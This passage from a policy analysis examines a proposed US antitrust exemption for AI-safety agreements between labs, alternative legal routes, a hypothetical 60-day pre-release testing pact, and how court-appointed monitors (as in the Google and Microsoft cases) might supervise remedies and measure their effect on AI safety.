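In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to exempt some safety agreements from antitrust law. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) contains two exemptions, one for exchanges of information and assistance, and one for agreements to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. This goes much further than two descriptions of the bill suggest. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) presents it as a defence against Chinese espionage, and Kitson describes it as a limited exemption for sharing data on threats.

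Both apply only to listed risks, which include help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, theft or distillation by China and three other countries, and AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down. Self-improving AI counts if the self-improvement creates a substantial risk of one of those outcomes.

Labs that relied on either exemption would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to address a listed risk, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action serving any other purpose. Before starting a delay, they would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing, describing the risk and the restriction. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop even a good-faith agreement if it was likely to increase the listed risks overall, for instance by letting a careless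 developer take the lead.

An official asked to comment on the bill could point out four gaps:

- Labs must give notice before a delay begins, but the bill sets no waiting period, so a notice sent an hour earlier would apparently do.
- An agreed delay could last indefinitely.
- The notice stays secret, so customers and smaller developers might never learn of the agreement.
- The bill says that the exemption for sharing information does not permit boycotts or dividing up markets, but it does not say this about the exemption for delays. Labs that jointly refused to supply a class of customers might therefore claim protection, although they would still have to prove their purpose.

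A 30-day waiting period, an expiry date and a published summary would help with the first three, and extending the ban on boycotts to cover delays would close the fourth. An amendment by Representative Bob Latta (House Rules Committee, 2026) would send the notice to the FTC as well.

The sponsors have tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow version in that bill earlier in the year. By early December, there was no public sign that Congress had enacted it. The exemption's model, the cybersecurity law of 2015, may also lapse, since a stopgap extends its protections only until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

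### Whether labs need an exemption

Felstead proposes several reforms. Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge some joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for restrictions that respond to a specific danger, with a time limit and a review. Congress could also copy the 2015 cybersecurity exemption. Without new legislation, the FTC and the Justice Department could issue guidance or encourage labs to ask for a formal opinion on a particular plan.

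The labs' request has met strong opposition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a "ruse" and offer a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership. The Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, implying that the leading labs want protection from competitors. An agreed slowdown could protect them if it applied to everyone or if the members controlled something that newcomers needed. A slowdown that newcomers could ignore would help them catch up.

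In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needs special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes them anonymously. Most oppose an exemption but would welcome guidance. One warns that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another thinks *Professional Engineers* may prevent agencies from weighing safety against competition at all, and a third would rather have the government regulate frontier models directly.

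The two sides are partly arguing about different agreements. Most sharing of warnings and test results is probably lawful already, so labs mainly need reassurance. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. The claim that antitrust law prevents cooperation comes largely from the labs and from supporters of the bill, including a Just Security article from an institute that advised the bill's sponsors. That claim is less convincing now that three leading labs have started working together without an exemption. Reassurance is not enough for an agreed slowdown, however, because guidance cannot make an illegal restriction lawful.

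### Six routes to permission

**Agency guidance** would show labs how federal enforcers interpret the law. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) was among those who asked for advice on AI safety. Guidance would not stop customers or state governments from suing.

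A business review letter gives the Justice Department's view of a specific plan. Getting one often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent threat. But in 2020 the department promised answers within a week on plans to cooperate against Covid-19, and it could make the same promise for AI. Private plaintiffs could still sue, though a favourable letter might discourage them.

A standard-setting body can write a common test without an exemption. The law protects such bodies from triple damages if they register and follow fair procedures, but that protection does not cover the companies that take part.

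A statute offers the widest protection because it can also block private lawsuits, but it may take the longest. In cybersecurity, the statutory exemption came in 2015, 20 months after the agencies' 2014 guidance.

Government-ordered pacing largely avoids the problem of collusion, because each lab obeys the law instead of a promise to its rivals. Amodei has since moved towards this route. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes his November proposal for a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI, and reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. In an emergency, the government might be able to use Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets it sponsor "voluntary agreements" between competitors to address a threat to national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive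 agreement would work. The government used Section 708 for medical supplies in 2020.

A court-supervised decree, like the one in the smog case, normally settles a government lawsuit. The judge can enforce its terms and change them later. But in *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court said that a decree does not protect a company from claims by people who were not parties to the case.

### A 60-day testing window

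Suppose four leading labs want to sign this agreement:

> After training a frontier model, each lab will test it for dangerous capabilities for at least 60 days before release, and will let one other lab test it during that time. Any lab may test for longer, publish its own results or leave the agreement at any time. No lab will tell another its prices, its customers or its planned release date.

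The agreement sets a minimum, so it avoids the worst feature of the carmakers' agreements. But it still delays every model, and a lab that receives a rival's model for testing can work out the earliest date the rival could launch it. The labs could partly fix this by giving their models to an outside evaluator instead.

In a US court, the labs would argue that the 60-day window is ancillary to joint testing, and they would need evidence that the tests take that long. The 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice are only about four weeks, so the labs would have to justify the second month. If they couldn't, a court might well treat the extra time as a bare restriction on output.

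| Route | Speed | Protection | Risk of abuse | Result for the 60-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Months | Weak: federal enforcers only, and not binding | Low | Joint testing is probably fine, but the shared delay stays doubtful |
| Business review letter | A week to many months | Moderate: the Justice Department's current intentions | Low if the labs disclose everything | Possible approval if the tests need 60 days |
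| Standard-setting body | Months to years | Moderate: normally the rule of reason | Moderate: large labs may write the rules | Lawful as a recommended test that each lab adopts alone, but risky as a binding promise |
| Banks–Schiff bill | Unknown | Strong against US claims | High unless Congress closes the gaps | Covered if the notice names a listed risk and the labs prove their purpose |
| Government order | Fast once a law exists | Very strong | Moderate: labs may lobby for rules that suit them | Lawful, because no agreement is necessary |
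| Court-supervised decree | Usually years | Limited to the parties | Low while the judge supervises | Available only as part of a settlement |

Even the bill might not protect the labs. A standing window for every new model is not obviously a response to a specific risk, and a lab that also used the time to fix ordinary bugs or prepare its marketing would weaken its claim to an exclusive purpose. The labs would have a stronger legal case if the window applied only to models that showed a listed danger in early tests.

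The bill would not protect them in Europe, where the Commission would probably regard a shared delay as a restriction of technical development. Under Article 101(3), indispensability would be the hardest condition, because the Commission would ask why each lab could not test for 60 days by itself. The labs could answer that a lab that waited alone would lose customers to one that didn't, but they would need internal documents to prove it. They could also ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter, which it can issue on new questions.

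Any of the four labs can adopt the 60-day wait on its own without permission, as long as it would wait regardless of what the others did. All four can also lobby together for a law that makes the wait compulsory. Such a law would bind developers that would never have signed the agreement, and their models may be the ones that most need the extra testing.

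## Supervising a remedy and measuring its effect on safety

A company that loses a competition case still runs the systems it has to open, and it often gains more from complying slowly than from complying well. An authority that orders access or limits a cloud partner's influence therefore has to keep checking that the company complies.

### Monitors, reports and penalties

In merger cases, the European Commission usually requires the companies to appoint a monitoring trustee, often an accounting or consulting firm, to check that the companies keep their promises. The companies propose the trustee and pay its fees, but the Commission must approve the choice.

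The Commission has less freedom when it imposes an order in an abuse-of-dominance case. In 2007 the EU's Court of First Instance held that the Commission had no legal basis for making Microsoft pay for a trustee with independent powers to question staff and inspect source code. In such cases, officials may find it easier to get a technical monitor through a commitment the company offers.

Companies also report on themselves. Gatekeepers under the DMA must send the Commission compliance reports and employ compliance officers who are independent of their operating businesses. Self-reporting is weakest where only the company has the figures. *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026) describes DuckDuckGo's complaint about one such gap. Search engines that license Google's data must pass external audits, but no external auditor checks the figures Google reports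 for its costs and for how much data its privacy filter removes. DuckDuckGo competes with Google and has an interest in cheaper data, but its complaint is sound, because those figures help to determine the price and value of what rivals receive.

These reports carry weight because companies can be penalised for not complying. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaching the DMA, or 20 per cent for a repeated breach, and can add daily penalties until the gatekeeper complies. In the United States, a company that disobeys a court's judgment risks being held in contempt.

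### The Google search committee

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to pay for a technical committee of five experts in fields such as software, AI, economics and data security. The Justice Department, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two.

The committee can interview Google's staff, copy documents, enter premises and use any system that the staff can use. It can also study Google's source code and algorithms. Rivals can complain to it, and it can withhold their names from Google. If it suspects that Google is breaking the judgment or working around its purpose, it must tell the plaintiffs immediately. It can't punish Google itself, so the plaintiffs decide whether to go back to court and the judge decides what happens next.

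The judgment doesn't instruct the committee to look for effects on AI safety, and committee members can't speak publicly about their work. An authority that wants to know how an order affects safety should therefore specify in the order what to measure and which figures the monitor will publish.

Judge Mehta allowed a year for setting up the committee and appointed the first three members on 21 January 2026. PYMNTS reported that the Justice Department had recommended Tammy Savage as chair, the states had recommended Gerry Campbell, and Google had recommended John Abowd. It also reported that Google wanted the posts to be part-time. Shopifreaks' *DOJ names technical committee for Google search remedy* (2026) describes Savage as a former Microsoft general manager, Campbell as a search veteran and Abowd as a Cornell professor. Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting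 remedies to Google search monopoly* reports that the court later approved Dirk Bergemann, a Yale professor, and CJ Saretto, a technology executive, as the last two members.

The first three members could not start work until 30 March, because the parties were still negotiating their contracts. The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) describes the position on 4 May:

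- Google had sent its first draft of the source-code agreement in mid-April, four months after the judgment, and nobody had signed it.
- The committee had asked on 2 April to interview a Google employee about data security, and Google had not yet named anyone.
- The plaintiffs had rejected Google's first candidate for compliance officer and approved the second.
- Rivals would get data and search results in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest.

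The plaintiffs wrote this account, and some of the delay came from ordinary negotiation. Still, the judgment's six-year term began in February 2026, so rivals will lose about a year of it if the data arrive in early 2027. An order could avoid this by starting its term on the day the first recipient gets working access.

Google also wanted its lawyers to see every third-party document the committee considered in making a recommendation. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) gives them only the material the committee relied on, because Mehta feared that broader access would deter rivals from speaking openly. In June, according to May's *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* (2026), he accepted that Google deserved some additional information about the committee itself. An AI evaluator has even more reason than a rival to fear exposure,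 because a lab can refuse to renew the evaluator's access. A monitor for an evaluator-access order would need the same power to keep a complainant's name confidential.

A similar argument has begun in a second case. In September 2026 a federal court in Virginia ordered Google to connect its advertising products more closely with those of its rivals (Department of Justice, 2026). Google must also appoint an antitrust monitor (Hale, 2026, *Google's ad tech monopoly will remain, but must relax rules*). By October the two sides disagreed about the monitor's powers and about whether Google should have six or twelve months to open its ad exchange (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*).

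### What happened with Microsoft

The Google committee is modeled on one that supervised Microsoft after a 2002 judgment. US courts had found that Microsoft illegally protected its Windows monopoly. Among other things, the judgment required Microsoft to license the protocols that Windows computers use to communicate with its servers, so that rival servers could also work with Windows.

| | Microsoft, 2002 | Google, 2025 |
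|---|---|---|
| Members | Three | Five |
| Expertise | Software design and programming | Software, search, AI, economics, behavioural science, privacy and security |
| Source code | Access under a confidentiality agreement | The same, and algorithms |
| Reports to the plaintiffs | Every six months | Every three months for three years, then every six |
| Use of its findings in court | Not allowed as evidence | Allowed as evidence when a plaintiff enforces the judgment |
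| Planned length | Five years | Six years |

Companies that licensed the protocols needed documentation to build anything with them, and Microsoft's was incomplete and full of errors. The committee's engineers tested the documentation by trying to write working software from it. In 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite much of it and to extend this part of the judgment by two years. Under its own order on Microsoft's server interfaces, the European Commission fined the company €280.5 million that July for failing to supply complete documentation.

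In January 2008, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly extended the other expiring parts of the US judgment because the documentation she had ordered more than five years earlier was still incomplete. The parties later agreed to a further extension. The judgment ended in May 2011, eight and a half years after it began.

In *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google*, Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026) nevertheless consider the Microsoft committee a success. They credit its office on Microsoft's premises, its access to staff and code, and its ability to turn the judgment's broad language into measurable targets. The paper's contributors include employees of DuckDuckGo and another company with a stake in the Google case, so they have reasons to favour a strong committee. The history supports their main point, because engineers who tried to use the documentation could identify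 errors that lawyers would have missed. But the committee could not make Microsoft fix those errors quickly.

An order giving evaluators access to an unreleased model could fail in the same way. A lab might provide an account on the promised day, but with missing instructions, low usage limits or a filter still switched on. The monitor should run a standard set of tests through the account before the evaluators' allotted time begins.

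The Google judgment deals with extensions more directly. For four years after it expires, any plaintiff with evidence that Google violated it can ask the court to enforce it for at least four more years. That makes delay riskier for Google. However, the plaintiffs would have to prove a violation, and slow negotiation may not be one.

### Reviews of past remedies

In a 2017 report, the FTC examined how well 89 of its merger orders from 2006 to 2012 had worked. For 50 of them, its staff interviewed buyers, competitors and customers and collected sales figures. The staff counted an order as a success if competition returned to its earlier level within about two or three years.

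By that standard, every sale of an ongoing business succeeded, compared with about 70 per cent of sales of selected assets, such as a product line or a factory. An earlier FTC study of sales from the 1990s found a similar gap: 19 of 22 sales of ongoing businesses succeeded, compared with 9 of 15 sales of selected assets. A buyer of selected assets has to find its own staff, suppliers and support systems, and may discover too late that something essential is missing.

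The FTC was judging its own work, relied heavily on interviews and did not estimate what prices would have been without the mergers. In *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2014), the economist John Kwoka combined published studies that measured prices before and after individual mergers, most of them in the United States, and found an average increase of about 7 per cent. Prices also tended to rise after mergers that the agencies had allowed with conditions, and the increases were larger with behavioural conditions than with forced sales.

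Two FTC economists, Michael Vita and David Osinski, replied that Kwoka had drawn broad conclusions from a small and unrepresentative set of mergers. Their criticism is strongest for behavioural conditions, where he had very few cases. Agencies also tend to attach conditions to the more worrying mergers, so prices might have risen further without those conditions. Kwoka's figures therefore give reason to doubt the FTC's high success rate, but they are a poor guide to how often any type of remedy fails.

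The European Commission's 2005 review of 96 merger remedies was more cautious than the FTC's. It rated 57 per cent fully effective and 24 per cent partly effective, and found access remedies particularly hard to get right because the terms of access were difficult to set. Remedies for distribution can also have small effects. Research cited in *Google Avoids Breakup but Faces New Data Sharing Requirements* (Rinehart, 2025) found that the screen letting European Android users choose a search engine from 2020 moved market share by about one percentage point.

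None of these reviews measured safety, but the FTC's finding suggests how a forced sale in AI could reduce it. A buyer that received a model's weights but not the people who built and monitored its safeguards would own a selected asset, and might run the model less safely than the seller did. An authority that orders such a sale should include the safety staff, their test data and their incident records.

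### Signs that safety has changed

An authority needs a baseline to tell whether a remedy changed safety. The baseline should cover the year before the lab learned that a remedy was likely, because the lab might improve its conduct during the case and relax afterwards. The table lists five measures that a monitor could collect, with a public starting figure where one exists.

| Measure | How to count it | Baseline | How it can mislead |
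|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators admitted | Independent organisations that tested a model before release in the past year | OpenAI announced four embedded assessors in November 2026 | The lab may choose lenient ones |
| Days of pre-release access | Median working days for each evaluator and model | Two evaluators each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 | The account may not work for part of that time |
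| Depth of access | Six steps, from the public interface to work inside the lab | In early 2026, METR read the raw reasoning of models at four labs | A lab may open one model fully and others barely at all |
| Share of computing power spent on safety | Safety research and pre-release testing, divided by the total | None is public, so the authority must demand a year of figures | The lab may relabel other work as safety |
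| Time between releases | Median days between new frontier models | OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 at intervals of 97 and 29 days in 2025 | A long gap may mean that training failed |

The OpenAI intervals depend on what counts as a new model. If the monitor counted GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as updates to GPT-5, neither gap would appear in the figures. The monitor should define "new model" and "safety spending" before the remedy starts and keep those definitions until it ends.

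All five measures describe effort or opportunity, so a lab could improve on every one and still release a dangerous model. The monitor should also record how many serious flaws evaluators found before each release, how many the lab fixed, and how many were discovered only afterwards.

### Six labs and twenty combinations

Even good data may not show whether the remedy caused a change, because there are so few frontier labs. Suppose an order covers three of six labs. Over the next year, median pre-release access rises by 12, 9 and 7 days at the covered labs, and by 3, 2 and 0 days at the others. The average increase is almost eight days larger at the covered labs, and each covered lab had a larger increase than any uncovered lab.

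The number of ways to choose three labs out of six is:

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

If the order had no effect, the six increases would have been the same whichever labs it covered. If every choice of three labs was also equally likely, the covered labs would be the three with the largest increases one time in 20. That probability, 0.05, is the one-sided p-value, the chance of a result at least this favourable if the remedy did nothing. A larger effect can't reduce it, so the p-value would still be 0.05 if access had risen by 100 days at each covered lab.

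Any less perfect result gives a higher p-value. If the covered labs had gained 12, 9 and 3 days and the others 7, 2 and 0, two of the 20 combinations would be at least as favourable, and the p-value would be 0.10. An authority that also wants to detect harm has to count equally extreme results in the opposite direction, which doubles the lowest possible p-value to 0.10.

Real cases are usually harder to evaluate than this example. Most orders cover one company, and if only one lab out of six is covered, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.17. Authorities also choose companies because they are dominant, so the covered labs may already have been following a different trend. The uncovered labs may respond to the order too, for instance by releasing models faster when a rival has to wait, which would make them a poor comparison.

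Testing all five measures also increases the risk of a false positive. If the measures were independent and the remedy had no effect, there would be a 23 per cent chance that at least one would be statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The authority should name its main measure in advance.

Collecting more data from the same six labs makes each lab's figure more accurate but doesn't add to the 20 combinations. Staggering the starting dates increases the number of possible assignments. If the order eventually covered all six labs, and the authority drew lots to decide which one started in each of six quarters, there would be 720 possible sequences, and the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.001. An authority could rarely justify delaying a remedy for proven harm in this way, but it might do so when it lacked the staff to supervise every lab at once.

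With so few labs, documents will often be better evidence than statistics. If a lab's emails show that it planned a one-week test and extended it to four weeks because of the order, the monitor knows what caused the change at that lab. The monitor should ask for the release plan before each launch and the reasons for any later change.

### How remedies fail

| Failure | Warning sign | Possible response |
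|---|---|---|
| Late compliance | The company disputes each step in turn, or sends first drafts close to a deadline | Daily penalties, and a term that starts when access works |
| Unusable data | Few eligible companies take a licence, or those that do stop using the data | Have the monitor build a test product with the data |
| Security as a pretext | The company can't name a specific threat, or its own product takes the same risk | Require a published test that applies to both |
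| A monitor without AI expertise | The monitor repeats the company's claims about what is feasible | Hire engineers, and let outside experts check disputed claims |
| A remedy overtaken by new products | Customers move to a service that the order doesn't cover | Define products by what they do, and review the definition every year |

Only one company took a licence for Google's original search dataset in the EU, which was the second warning sign. To catch such problems early, Arnao and colleagues want Google to report regularly on how long rivals wait for access, how much data they get and how many of them complain. They would presume a problem in any dispute that lasts more than 30 days. A monitor could apply the same rule to disputes between labs and evaluators, but 30 days would be too long when the evaluator has only four weeks with a model.

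Finding AI experts for a monitor may be harder than finding software engineers was in 2002. Members and staff of the Google committee can't work for Google or its competitors for a year after they leave, unless the court allows it. The Department of Justice and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026) proposes a list of competitors that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek and SpaceXAI, which are the companies an AI engineer would be most likely to join next. The ban protects confidential information and discourages members from favouring a future employer, so shortening it would be a mistake. Instead, the company under the order could pay departing staff for the year, or the monitor could borrow people from universities and government AI institutes.

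New products can also make a remedy less useful before it has taken full effect. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, notes that shortly after the judgment against Google, Apple signed a multi-year deal to build Gemini into Siri. Sharma, whose research received funding from a Google competitor, doubts that the limits on Google's distribution contracts will achieve much and is more hopeful about data sharing and access to search results. The judgment covers general AI assistants, but the shared data will help rivals less if people increasingly use the assistant built into their phone.

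Safety terms can go out of date even faster. A rule that lets evaluators test each model "before release" would not cover a lab's most capable model if the lab used it only internally. The order could also let evaluators test models before their first substantial internal use, and require the monitor to report each year on any frontier model that no evaluator has tested.
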